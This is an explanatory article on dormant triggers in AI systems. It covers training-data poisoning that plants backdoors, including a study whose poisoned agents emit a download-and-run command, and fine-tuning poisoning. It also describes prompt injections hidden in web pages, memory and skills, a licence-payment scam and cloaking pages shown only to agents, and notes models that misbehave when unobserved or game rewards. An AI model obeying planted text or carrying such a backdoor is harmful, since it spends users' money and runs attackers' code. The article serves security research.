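# Dormant triggers in AI model weights and in the content AI agents read

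## What a dormant trigger is and where it can be stored

A dormant trigger is a signal that switches an AI system from ordinary behaviour to behaviour that an attacker chose in advance. Until the signal appears, the system works as its users expect. Attackers have two broad ways of hiding the rule that links the signal to the behaviour. They can train it into the model, usually by slipping chosen documents into the training data, or they can leave it in text that the model will read later while doing a task, such as a web page, an email, a tool description or a note in the system's own memory.

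Dormant triggers matter more now that companies run language models as agents, programs that search, send messages and change files on a user's behalf. A hidden rule that can make a chatbot produce bad text can make an agent move money or delete files, if its operator has given it the necessary access.

### The model and the software around it

A language model is a large neural network, a mesh of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and training adjusts these weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers start with pretraining, in which they run billions or trillions of examples through the network over weeks or months to get a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, they turn this text predictor into an assistant or agent by training it further on chosen examples (fine-tuning) and by rewarding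 good outputs and penalising bad ones (reinforcement learning). After that, the weights don't change unless someone trains the model again.

From then on, only the text in front of the model changes. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as the set of tokens, or word fragments, that the model works from when it generates output. The context holds the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and anything the software has added. It is limited in size, so most material stays outside until a task calls for it. Retrieval means fetching that material, either before the model starts or while it works. Tools are functions that the model can call, for example to search the web or run a command, and their results go back into the context. Memory consists of notes that an agent saves outside the context and that return to it later,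 sometimes in a different session.

The harness is the software that does all this fetching, saving and running. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides it into eight components and illustrates them with a research agent that browses the web. The agent's operator uses the harness to set which pages and notes reach the model, give it a search tool, instruct it to prefer primary sources, confine it to certain sites and one project folder, and require the user's approval before it submits a form. The paper's definition of a harness excludes the model's weights and the environment the agent works on, such as the code it is editing. The choice of harness can affect performance a good deal. The paper cites a coding benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another.

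### Implant, trigger and payload

Suppose a bookkeeper has secretly agreed with a swindler that when an invoice from one particular supplier arrives, the bookkeeper will pay it into the swindler's account. No such invoice comes for eleven months, and an auditor who checks every payment from those months finds them all correct. The secret agreement is the implant, the supplier's invoice is the trigger, and the diverted payment is the payload.

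The invoice itself is harmless, and an honest bookkeeper would pay it correctly. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) similarly distinguishes the implant from the trigger in AI systems and notes that a trigger may do nothing in a system that lacks the implant. The payload also depends on access. A crooked bookkeeper who cannot reach the bank account can only write a suspicious memo, and an AI system whose harness allows only chat is limited in much the same way.

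Matsuoka writes the whole arrangement as a conditional policy, a rule for how the system's behaviour depends on its circumstances. With the circumstances gathered into one symbol, *s*, it reads:

$$
p_\theta(a \mid s) =
\begin{cases}
p_{\text{mal}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s) = 1 \\
p_{\text{benign}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s) = 0
\end{cases}
$$

The left side is the probability that the system produces *a*, which may be text or an action such as a bank transfer. The model's weights are θ. The circumstances have four parts, *s* = (*x*, *e*, *m*, *h*): *x* is the current conversational input, *e* is the state of the environment (retrieved documents and tool descriptions, for instance), *m* is persistent memory or configuration, and *h* is the state of the harness, including its policy on what the agent may do. The test *T* equals 1 when the trigger is present in those circumstances and 0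 otherwise. The system follows the malicious pattern of behaviour, *p*<sub>mal</sub>, when *T* is 1 and the normal one, *p*<sub>benign</sub>, when *T* is 0. Both are probabilities, so the trigger may not produce the payload every time it is present.

If the bookkeeper is an AI agent that pays bills, *T* becomes 1 when an invoice from the chosen supplier appears in *e*. *T* can also depend on all four inputs together, so the rule can combine several conditions. It might require the supplier's invoice, a request in German, and a harness that lets the agent pay without asking. An implant with that rule would stay inactive in any test that left out the payment tool. Matsuoka's list of possible triggers includes rare words, fixed phrases, combinations of ordinary terms and dates, a particular set of permissions, and a state that builds up over several turns of conversation. An attacker wants the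 payload whenever *T* = 1, normal usefulness whenever *T* = 0, and few accidental activations.

The formula's sharp step from 0 to 1 describes the attacker's aim better than it describes a trained network. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published work on finding implants in model weights, which they describe as conditional instructions that the model has learned. In theory, only the exact trigger phrase should activate an implant. The researchers found that partial or corrupted versions often did so too, and in some models a single token of the original phrase was enough.

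### Four homes for the same rule

Nothing in the formula fixes where the rule sits. The bill-paying agent could come to divert the same invoice in at least four ways.

The rule could be in the model's weights, θ, because somebody trained the model on examples in which that supplier's invoices go to the wrong account. This is called a weight backdoor. Creating one by placing documents in the training data is called data poisoning, and experiments have produced weight backdoors this way. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), uses the term model poisoning when the attacker builds the harmful model and offers it to others.

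The dormant trigger could be in *e*. The attacker writes the instruction into a page of payment terms that the agent consults before paying, and the agent follows it as if the operator had written it. The page contains an environmental implant, and the attack is an indirect prompt injection because the model receives the text as data but treats it as an instruction.

It could also be in *m*. Weeks earlier, the agent read an email and saved a note that the supplier had changed banks. The email is gone, but the note remains as a stored implant and returns when the supplier's name next comes up. The software's search function performs part of the role of *T* here, since the note doesn't reach the model until a related request retrieves it.

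Finally, the rule could be in *h*, for example a skill, which is a package of instructions and sometimes scripts that a user installs to teach an agent a task. The boundary between *m* and *h* is loose. Matsuoka's definitions put configuration under *m* and policy under *h*, and a file of standing instructions that the agent loads at startup could go under either. The label matters little as long as one knows which file to inspect.

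All four versions can leave the same line in the payment log, but they differ in who could have put the rule there and what would remove it. The table summarizes Matsuoka's survey of storage places.

| Where the rule sits | Who can write there | What clears it | Does it travel with the model file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights, or an adapter (a small add-on set of weights) | The developer, anyone who fine-tunes or edits the model, anyone who gets documents into the training data | Replacing the model or adapter with a known-good copy | Yes |
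| Metadata bundled with the model file | Anyone who repackages the file and publishes it again | Reinstalling the whole package from a clean source | Yes, with the weights unchanged |
| Agent memory and retrieval stores | Users, the agent itself, and outsiders whose text the agent saves | Rebuilding the store from records of known origin | No |
| Harness: startup instructions, skills, tool descriptions, settings | The operator, authors of extensions, and in some designs the agent | Restoring the settings and rebuilding the extensions from clean copies | No |
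| Outside content: web pages, documents, emails | Anyone who can publish a page or send a message | Clearing the context, and keeping the agent away from the source | No |

The metadata row is a borderline case. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed that a conditional rule can be stored in the formatting instructions inside a model file, where a check of the weights alone would miss it. In the harness row, an extension can write into the files that an agent reads at startup, and removing the extension does not necessarily delete what it wrote. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that the effect usually outlasts the removal.

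Ordinary malware inside a model package runs as soon as somebody loads the file. Unlike a dormant trigger, it does not depend on a rule the model has learned or on text the model reads, and conventional malware scanners are the first defence against it.

### A planted rule or a planted signal

Writers often use the phrase "trigger planted in the environment", which has two easily confused meanings.

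In one case, the outside content contains the whole rule. The payment-terms page includes both the condition and the instruction, and the model's weights contain no trigger. Any agent that reads the page and is prone to following such text could divert the invoice, whichever company trained its model.

In the other, the rule is stored in the weights and the environment supplies only the signal. Two early papers on agents described this case. *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (2024) separates attacks whose trigger is in the user's request from attacks whose trigger is in something the agent observes while working. Its example is a shopping agent trained to prefer Adidas. When the user asks for shoes without naming a brand, the agent searches normally, Adidas products appear in the results, and the agent picks one without considering whether another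 product would suit the user better. *BadAgent* (2024) similarly distinguishes "active" attacks, in which the attacker puts the trigger into the model's input, from "passive" ones, in which the attacker puts it into the agent's environment. In both papers, the attacker has already tampered with the model.

The shopping case also shows that an attacker may not need to plant the signal in the environment. Shops already list Adidas products. The attacker only has to choose a trigger that will eventually appear on its own.

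Cleanup after an attack depends on which kind of dormant trigger was used. If a web page holds the whole rule, taking it down ends the attack unless an agent has already copied the rule into its memory. If the page holds only a signal, the rule remains in every copy of the model after the page is gone, and the next page with the same signal will set it off. To find out which kind it is, an investigator could give the suspect page to a different model with a trusted history. If that model also misbehaves, the page probably holds the rule. If it behaves well, the result is less informative, since the trusted model may just be better at ignoring instructions in web pages.

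Matsuoka describes a mixed case, in which a weak tendency in the weights becomes a working rule only when text in the context completes it.

### When a prompt injection counts as dormant

Most prompt injections are not dormant. For example, an agent opens an email, finds an instruction to forward a file, and forwards it. The agent reads and follows the instruction in one session, a single bounded run with its own temporary context, and retains nothing after the session ends.

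*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions for an injection to outlive its session. The attacker's influence must persist in something that survives the session, such as memory, a file or a database. It must enter the context of a later session, and it must change what the agent does there in the way the attacker intended. A poisoned note that no later task retrieves has no effect, even though it has persisted. The original wording need not survive, since an agent that summarises a malicious document can carry the instruction forward in its own words. The attacker may have no contact with the system by the time the instruction takes effect. *MemHarmBench* (2026), a test of memory attacks, separates the original content from the later session by removing that content before the session begins.

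Matsuoka calls an implant *latent* if it changes the system's future behaviour but stays inactive under ordinary conditions, and *durable* if clearing the current context does not remove it. An email that appears in only one context is neither by these definitions, even if it contains a conditional instruction. It becomes a dormant implant once the agent stores it, summarises it into memory, or otherwise arranges for it to load again.

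A malicious web page that sits for a year before any agent opens it is harder to classify. The condition in its text seems the best guide to whether it is dormant. If the page's instruction applies only to agents that can make payments, many agents may read it without effect, and it is fair to call the implant dormant, though it is dormant on the page and not in any agent. If the instruction takes effect immediately on any agent that reads it, the page is unread rather than dormant.

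### Possible planters

Matsuoka's list of those who could introduce an implant includes the original developer, people who fine-tune, merge or compress models and pass them on, maintainers of packages and agent extensions, whoever configures the harness, a compromised download service, and outsiders who poison training data, memory or retrieval stores. Most are outsiders with no special access, insiders at the developer or the operator, or downstream parties who alter a finished model and republish it. Someone other than the person who planted the implant can also discover, buy or leak its trigger, and then use it against every copy of the affected model.

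An AI agent could also plant a trigger. Coding agents already write parts of their own harness code and settings, as Gertler and colleagues note, and agents with memory write notes for their own later sessions. Injected text could lead an agent to put a conditional rule in those files, or the agent could do so without any outside attacker. Matsuoka distinguishes a related case, in which a model may behave badly only under certain conditions, such as when it appears to be unobserved, as an unintended by-product of training. This can look just like a backdoor from outside, but nobody planted it, so there is nobody to trace.

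Matsuoka reviewed public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no forensically confirmed case of a learned backdoor in the weights of a released model, but did find confirmed cases of malicious skills for agents in public registries.

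## How poisoned training data puts a trigger into model weights

Researchers have no confirmed case of data poisoning to examine, so they poison their own models. They write harmful documents, mix them into a training corpus, train a model on it and check what happens when the trigger appears. The largest experiment on how many documents this takes, from October 2025, used a trivial payload. In October 2026, another team tried a payload that could do damage, a command that lets an attacker run any program on the agent's machine.

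### From a web page to a deployed agent

Pretraining corpora consist largely of public web text, so an attacker could plant poisoned text in a blog post, a forum answer or a Wikipedia edit without any access to the developer. A crawler, which downloads web pages in bulk, then has to pick up the page. The developer's software extracts the plain text and filters out duplicates, spam and poor writing.

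Most planted text would get lost on the way. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the losses for one channel, the comment sections under web pages. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers start from, and found comment systems on 3.4% of them. On saved copies of such pages they replaced real comments with poisoned ones, and the text extractor kept 71.9% of these. The filters behind Dolma 3, an openly documented training corpus, then passed 5.5% of what remained. The chance that a randomly chosen page carries the poison all the way into the corpus is the product of the three:

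$$
0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013
$$

That is 0.13%, about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than the poisoned ones, so most of the loss had little to do with the planted text. The same researchers found that text in automated advertisements never reaches the corpus, because the page source that such crawlers save doesn't include it. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. In the researchers' test, rewriting removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims that one company's products are better than another's.

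During training, the model predicts each next token in a stretch of text, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more likely. In the same way, a document in which the payload follows the trigger makes the payload slightly more likely after the trigger. With enough repetitions, this association becomes part of the weights, alongside millions of harmless ones, such as "sincerely" after "yours".

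The developer next post-trains the model, usually on a smaller and better guarded dataset. Post-training could erase the association, weaken it or leave it intact. Finally, someone connects the model to tools and deploys it as an agent. The trigger can then reach the model through the user, a file or a web page.

### A count of documents, not a share of the corpus

Researchers used to state the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, trained models of roughly 600 million to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable weights), and post-trained them as chatbots. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. Two of these used a trigger to make the model produce gibberish or repeat the private contents of a prompt. The third needed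 no trigger and made the model favour one product or false fact over another. The fourth attack, a trigger meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not measurably survive post-training. The gibberish attack had a measurable effect even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

If an attacker has to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, the attack gets harder with each new generation of models, because larger models train on more text.

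Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly the same as models and their training corpora grow, at least for simple backdoors. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard rule of thumb for making the best use of training compute. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each corpus and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

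Each poisoned document consisted of a snippet of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. A model that had learned the association would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. To measure this, the researchers had the model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the outputs, which is high when a text's tokens are improbable. A rise of more than 50 meant visibly broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100.

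The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model (600 million parameters) and 0.00016% of the corpus for the largest (13 billion). They were enough to poison both models, although the larger one was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text. If the attack had required a fixed percentage of the corpus, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 for the largest.

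The large amount of clean text doesn't dilute the poison, probably in part because clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, so training on it does little to change what the model predicts after the trigger. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, as Souly and colleagues point out, and this could offset any dilution.

A second set of experiments supports the idea that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. The team continued training a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family, using a different payload, a switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Each poisoned example was less effective when many were in the same batch, the group of examples used for a single adjustment of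 the weights. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the rule, so spreading the poisoned examples across more batches may help the attacker.

The number of poisoned documents needed is only nearly constant across model sizes. In Anthropic's published charts, the smallest model ended with a perplexity rise of about 240 after 250 poisoned documents, and the larger ones with roughly 400 to 500. With 500 documents, the differences mostly disappeared.

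Gibberish is also about the easiest payload to teach, because any nonsense will do. A gibberish backdoor can make a service unusable, but it can't be used to steal files. Matsuoka cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could install a complex data-theft policy in a frontier model. The main experiment also did not include post-training. Souly and colleagues simulated post-training on a small scale by training the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, and the language-switching backdoor almost vanished. However, that training targeted the payload directly, and a real developer would not know which payload to target.

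### Teaching a model to run an attacker's command

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses both gaps by using a harmful payload and a full course of post-training. The payload is a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and immediately runs it. The model only has to memorise one fixed command, but the attacker can change what the attack does at any time, even long after training, by replacing the script on the server.

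The attacker in this experiment can only add documents to the pretraining corpus. The attacker does not know the model's design, the post-training data or the chat template (the hidden formatting that separates the user's messages from the model's replies). This makes it hard to write poisoned documents that resemble the situation in which the agent will encounter the trigger.

The team tried two ways of writing it. A *demonstration* is a made-up conversation in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the payload. Zhang's team had used this design. Since the attacker would not know the right chat template, Hu and colleagues spread their demonstrations over 32 other templates. A *declaration* is an ordinary-looking document, such as a manual page or a programmer's note on a software change, that mentions in passing that the trigger calls for the payload.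 It presents this as a fact instead of showing the model behaviour to imitate.

There was earlier evidence that a stated fact could change what a model does. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a different team, Hu, Wright and colleagues, trained models on invented documents claiming that Anthropic's Claude often games its tasks to score well. The documents discussed this behaviour without showing any examples, yet the largest model's rate of gaming rose from 4.7% to 9.1%. Realistic post-training then removed the most harmful effects and weakened the rest. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found that training on invented documents often implants something that behaves like a genuine belief.

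The poisoners also compared two kinds of trigger. Their *rare-string trigger* was a short run of characters that practically never occurs in normal text, so the attacker must later put it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. Their *ordinary-string trigger* was any file path containing the name of a certain AI company. Such paths may turn up in everyday requests on computers at that company or its customers. The user then supplies the trigger without knowing it, much as the shops do in the Adidas example.

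The models used the design of Qwen3, a family of open models, at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The team trained all of them from scratch on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a filtered web corpus, and replaced up to 0.1% of those tokens with poison. Another language model wrote the poisoned documents, which covered 20 technical domains with 500 topics in each. The declarations also came in 50 writing styles, which makes roughly half a million short declarations at the full 0.1%.

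Post-training used only clean data and had three stages:

- *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model imitates good answers. There were about 144,000 examples, nearly half of them on using a command line.
- *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The team used 9,369 pairs about safety.
- *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, and training favours the attempts that score above the others. The team used 200 command-line tasks with automatically checkable answers.

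### How much of the backdoor survived

Hu and colleagues tested the finished agents on about 1,000 new requests for each kind of trigger and had the model answer each request 32 times. Their main measure is the share of requests for which at least one of the 32 answers contained the payload. They argue that this suits a deployed agent, which may meet the trigger many times across many users, while the attacker needs only one success. For a user who meets the trigger once, the relevant measure is the single-attempt rate, which is much lower. The table gives averages over three training runs for declarations at the full 0.1%.

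| Trigger | Model size | Best of 32 after pretraining | Best of 32 after SFT | Best of 32 after DPO | Best of 32 after GRPO | Single attempt after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 0.6B | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary string | 1.7B | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary string | 4B | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6B | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
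| Rare string | 1.7B | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4B | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The backdoor looks weakest right after pretraining, before any clean training could have removed it. The researchers attribute this to the chat format used in their tests, which the raw model has not yet learned. Fine-tuning teaches the model to answer requests with commands, which allows the planted association to affect its output. DPO barely changes the results, and GRPO lowers most of the figures a little. A developer who tested only the raw model could therefore easily underestimate the backdoor.

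The averages combine widely varying results from training runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. With the ordinary trigger, the final best-of-32 figure ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but only from 87.9% to 96.7% for the 4-billion-parameter model.

Some requests were also far more vulnerable than others. In one of the 4-billion-parameter runs with the rare trigger, a single attempt produced the payload about 4% of the time. If every attempt on every request had carried that risk, 32 attempts would have produced the payload at least once on $1-(1-0.04)^{32}$, or about 73%, of requests. The measured figure was 20%, so the payload evidently came up repeatedly on some requests and hardly ever on most others.

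Demonstrations did much worse than declarations. With the ordinary trigger, they reached 3.2% at 4 billion parameters, against 92.7% for declarations. With the rare trigger, they reached 0.0%, against 10.5%. All four figures are best of 32. The team suggests, but did not directly test, that later training on clean conversations easily overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way but does not contradict a planted fact. Whatever the cause, the result is bad for defenders, because declarations lack the formatting that a filter can search for in fake conversations.

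The trigger alone may not explain the whole gap between ordinary and rare strings, because the requests also differed. The requests with ordinary triggers were about setting up software, and the published example asks the agent to use a remote setup script. Downloading and running a script is a natural response to that. For the rare trigger, the researchers deliberately left out requests to download or install anything, so the payload had to replace an unrelated command. The ordinary trigger may have succeeded partly because the payload suited the requests it appeared in.

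The controls made most other explanations less likely. Models trained without poison never produced the payload, with or without a trigger. After post-training, poisoned models never produced it on a standard set of 300 command-line requests, and produced it in at most 0.06% of answers to the rare-trigger requests with the trigger removed. No reported control removed the company's name from the software-setup requests, so it is unclear how much of the 92.7% depends on the name. The attack worked about equally well on file paths that had appeared in the poison and on new ones (92.2% and 92.0% after fine-tuning), so the model had learned a general pattern rather than a list of paths.

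Performance on ordinary tasks did not reveal the poisoning. At 4 billion parameters, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After all post-training, the poisoned models chose the right command name in 67.2% of command-line tasks, and the clean model did so in 64.6%. The poisoned models reproduced the full reference command in 11.5% of tasks, compared with 11.9% for the clean model.

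The team searched each of these agents' answers, which were at most 256 tokens long, for the download-and-run command, but the agents never ran this payload. The team also used another language model to check whether a sample of the commands would work if pasted into a terminal. It classified 98.5% as working for the ordinary trigger and 93.7% for the rare one.

### With fewer documents

Half a million documents is far more than 250. To test smaller doses, Hu and colleagues retrained the 4-billion-parameter model with fewer declarations and the rare trigger. In their comparison run, the full dose gave a best-of-32 rate of 20.0% after GRPO. The rate fell to 0.8% with 50,000 documents (0.01% of the corpus) and was 1.4% with 2,500 documents (0.0005%). Each figure comes from a single training run, so the slight rise between the two smaller doses is probably noise. The backdoor barely survived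 at the smallest dose, where the single-attempt rate was 0.07%.

All five runs with 250 documents scored 0.0%, for both triggers and at sizes up to 4 billion parameters. These documents were much shorter than the ones in the gibberish experiment, so the two results conflict less directly than they may seem to. At about 200 tokens each, 2,500 declarations contain roughly as much text as the 250 gibberish documents. But that amount of text reliably broke a model's output in the gibberish experiment, while in the declaration experiment it produced a command on about one request in seventy. The amount of poisoned text needed evidently depends heavily on the payload, and it may also depend heavily on clean post-training, which only the declaration experiment included.

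The same number of poisoned documents also gave different results at different model sizes. In further single runs, the team scaled the corpus with the model, as Souly's team had done. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the final best-of-32 rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Training runs vary too much for three numbers to establish a trend, but these results don't support the idea that a constant number of documents is enough for this payload. For the most successful attack, which used the ordinary trigger at 4 billion parameters, the team tried only 250 documents and the full half-million, so the number needed could lie almost anywhere between them.

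### What nobody has tested

Frontier models are orders of magnitude larger than 4 billion parameters. At the full dose of declarations, success rose with each increase in model size, and Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable. Graf and colleagues saw the opposite trend in smaller models, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, poisoned to prefer one company over another. Before post-training, the poison shifted preferences by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and largest models. After fine-tuning, 7.4 points remained in the smallest and 2.6 in the largest. When the planted questions and answers weren't labeled as a conversation, no effect remained in the largest model.

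The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which trend would continue. A general preference among companies has no trigger, so ordinary fine-tuning may affect it more often than a command tied to one kind of file path. The experiment with commands is closer to how an agent works, but its upward trend is based on three model sizes. Many developers now add a phase of high-quality data between pretraining and post-training, and its effect on poison is unknown.

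No experiment has followed a harmful payload along the whole route. Hu and colleagues added their documents to FineWeb after its makers had already filtered it, so their 0.1% is the share that reaches training, not the amount an attacker would have to publish. A filter might miss the documents because the declarations read like normal technical prose and the ordinary trigger contains no strange characters. But half a million documents recommending the same download command are conspicuously repetitive, and the team did not test a filter that looks for such repetition.

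Searching training data for a known trigger or payload won't detect poisoning if neither appears in the data. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models a secret response to a secret prompt without including either in the training data. They optimised other text so that training on it would teach the response, and less than 0.005% of the tokens was enough. They developed the method to let dataset owners prove that somebody had trained on their data.

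Every success with commands so far has used a fixed string that the model can memorise. It is not yet known whether poisoned pretraining data could make an agent adapt its commands to the machine it is using, or put a different subtle flaw into each program it writes. It is also not known whether such data could plant a trigger that combines several conditions, such as an invoice from one supplier together with a request in German.

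### Poisoning the fine-tuning data

An attacker can also poison a model during fine-tuning, without altering the pretraining corpus. A contractor who writes training examples could do this, as could anyone who fine-tunes an open model and passes it on. The Sleeper Agents experiments of 2024 planted their backdoors at this stage. Poisoning fine-tuning takes far fewer examples than poisoning pretraining, but the attacker needs access to a much smaller and more private dataset.

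Here too, Souly and colleagues found that the count mattered much more than the share. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, with datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They then fitted a curve to the attack success rate (ASR), with $n$ for the size of the dataset and $\beta$ for the number of poisoned examples:

$$
\text{ASR} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}
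$$

As $\beta$ grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and $n$ stops mattering. By this curve, an attacker who wants 80% success needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The formula depends on which mathematical operations the researchers allowed in the fit, so it is more a summary of their data than a general law. In a similar test through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, GPT-3.5 Turbo switched to German when it saw the trigger in more than 80% of trials after training on 50 to 90 poisoned examples. The size of the dataset again made little difference.

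The order of the examples mattered more. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning and enough clean examples followed, the success rate fell almost to zero.

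## How text planted in pages, documents and services reaches an agent

Poisoned training data has to pass a developer's filters and survive post-training before it can do harm. Text planted in pages, documents or services doesn't face either obstacle, but an agent has to find it, read it and obey it, and the harness has to allow the action. A payment scam that came to light in July 2026 shows all of these steps.

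### From a search result to a payment

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from the security company Zscaler, describes a scam in which attackers built a website that looks like documentation for a Python library, a package of reusable code. They filled the site with keywords so that it would rank highly in searches for help with the library. They also planted an instruction for AI agents in text positioned off the screen and in structured data meant for search engines, neither of which human visitors see. The instruction presents buying a $3 licence as the routine fix for an error message.

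Suppose a coding agent gets that error, searches the web and opens the page. The harness converts the page into a form the model can read and adds it to the context. The context now contains both the user's request and the attacker's instruction, and the model may treat buying the licence as part of the job. If the harness includes a payment tool and doesn't require the user to approve purchases, the payment goes through.

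Once the page is online, the chance that a given task ends this way is a product of five probabilities:

$$
P(A) = P(F)\cdot P(S \mid F)\cdot P(C \mid S)\cdot P(O \mid C)\cdot P(A \mid O)
$$

*F* means that the agent fetches the page, *S* that the instruction survives conversion, *C* that the harness places it in the model's context, *O* that the model obeys it, and *A* that the harness carries out the action. Each event requires the one before it, so the attack fails if any probability is zero. With made-up values of 0.001, 0.5, 0.8, 0.04 and 0.25, the product is 0.000004, or four payments per million tasks. A user might reasonably ignore that risk on any one task, but an attacker whose page could turn up in ten million tasks would expect forty payments.

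Much planted text fails because no agent fetches it. Some site owners publish a file called llms.txt to guide AI systems around their site. Common Crawl reports that the search-marketing company Ahrefs studied 137,210 domains and found that 28% had such a file, but that nobody had requested 97% of the files. Attackers can make it more likely that an agent fetches their text by manipulating search rankings, as the scammers did here. They can also email the instruction to someone whose agent reads the inbox.

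Conversion can remove an instruction from a page that the agent fetches. Servers send each page with HTTP headers, lines of technical information that browsers don't display. Andrews (2026) points out in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* that an instruction in a header reaches the model only if the fetching tool passes headers along. Text that remains after conversion may still not enter the context, because a harness may keep only the start of a long page or the passages that best match a query.

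Researchers can measure how often an agent obeys planted text separately from how often it encounters that text. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) records an agent's state at the first step where planted text is in its context, restarts the agent from that state many times, and counts how often it complies at any later step. Because every restart begins after exposure, the result doesn't depend on how hard the text was to find.

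An agent can obey a planted instruction without causing harm. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the attacker's target appears in a tool call, such as an email or a file deletion, and not if the model merely writes that it will comply. An operator can reduce *P*(*A* | *O*) to zero for the licence scam by withholding the payment tool. A spending limit may not be enough. A Zscaler research director told SC Media that the attackers may have chosen amounts of $1 to $5 because they fit within agents' typical limits.

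Zscaler's test favoured the attacker on most of these factors. Its agent had a payment tool, no spending limit and no real money. The planted instruction led 4 of 26 models to pay: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Zscaler does not report how often each model paid over repeated attempts, so 4 in 26 is the share of models that paid, not an attack success rate.

### Persuasion without an instruction

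Planted text doesn't have to contain an instruction. *AI Agent Traps* (2026), by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, sorts hostile content into six classes by target: the agent's perception, reasoning, memory, actions, the interaction of many agents, and the human overseer. The off-screen text in the licence scam targets perception, because it exploits the difference between what a person sees and what a machine reads.

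Attacks on reasoning are harder to recognise. An attacker might fill a page with confident, official-sounding praise for a product and never address the agent. An agent that recommends the product has relied on a bad source, as a person might, without disobeying its user. A filter that searches for suspicious commands will find nothing, but the formula still applies if *O* means that the model relies on the text.

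### Four ways to stay inactive

Many planted pages stay online for a year or more, and the text on them does nothing until an agent opens the page.

Some planted text is relevant only when an agent is doing a certain task. The fake licence is relevant when an agent is fixing an error, so a tester who asks an agent to summarise the page might see nothing wrong. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a personal website with hidden text that directs recruitment software to rate the site's owner as extremely qualified and turns other AI agents away. The owner can leave the page up indefinitely and wait for an employer's software to visit.

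A website can also show planted text only to AI agents. This is a form of cloaking, an old practice in which a server sends different pages to different visitors. Zychlinski's *A Whole New World* (2025) describes a server that examines a visitor's browser, network address and behaviour. If the visitor seems to be an AI agent, the server sends a page that looks the same as the normal one but contains hidden instructions. A person who checks the site in an ordinary browser gets the normal page.

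Cloaking depends on recognising agents, and some websites already try to do this. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the server had classified Common Crawl's crawler as an AI bot, and 136 of them had. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) tries to tell different AI agents apart by the timing of their traffic, the details of their connections and the way they use a page. Franklin and colleagues note that a law requiring agents to identify themselves would let honest websites recognise them but would also help dishonest ones target them.

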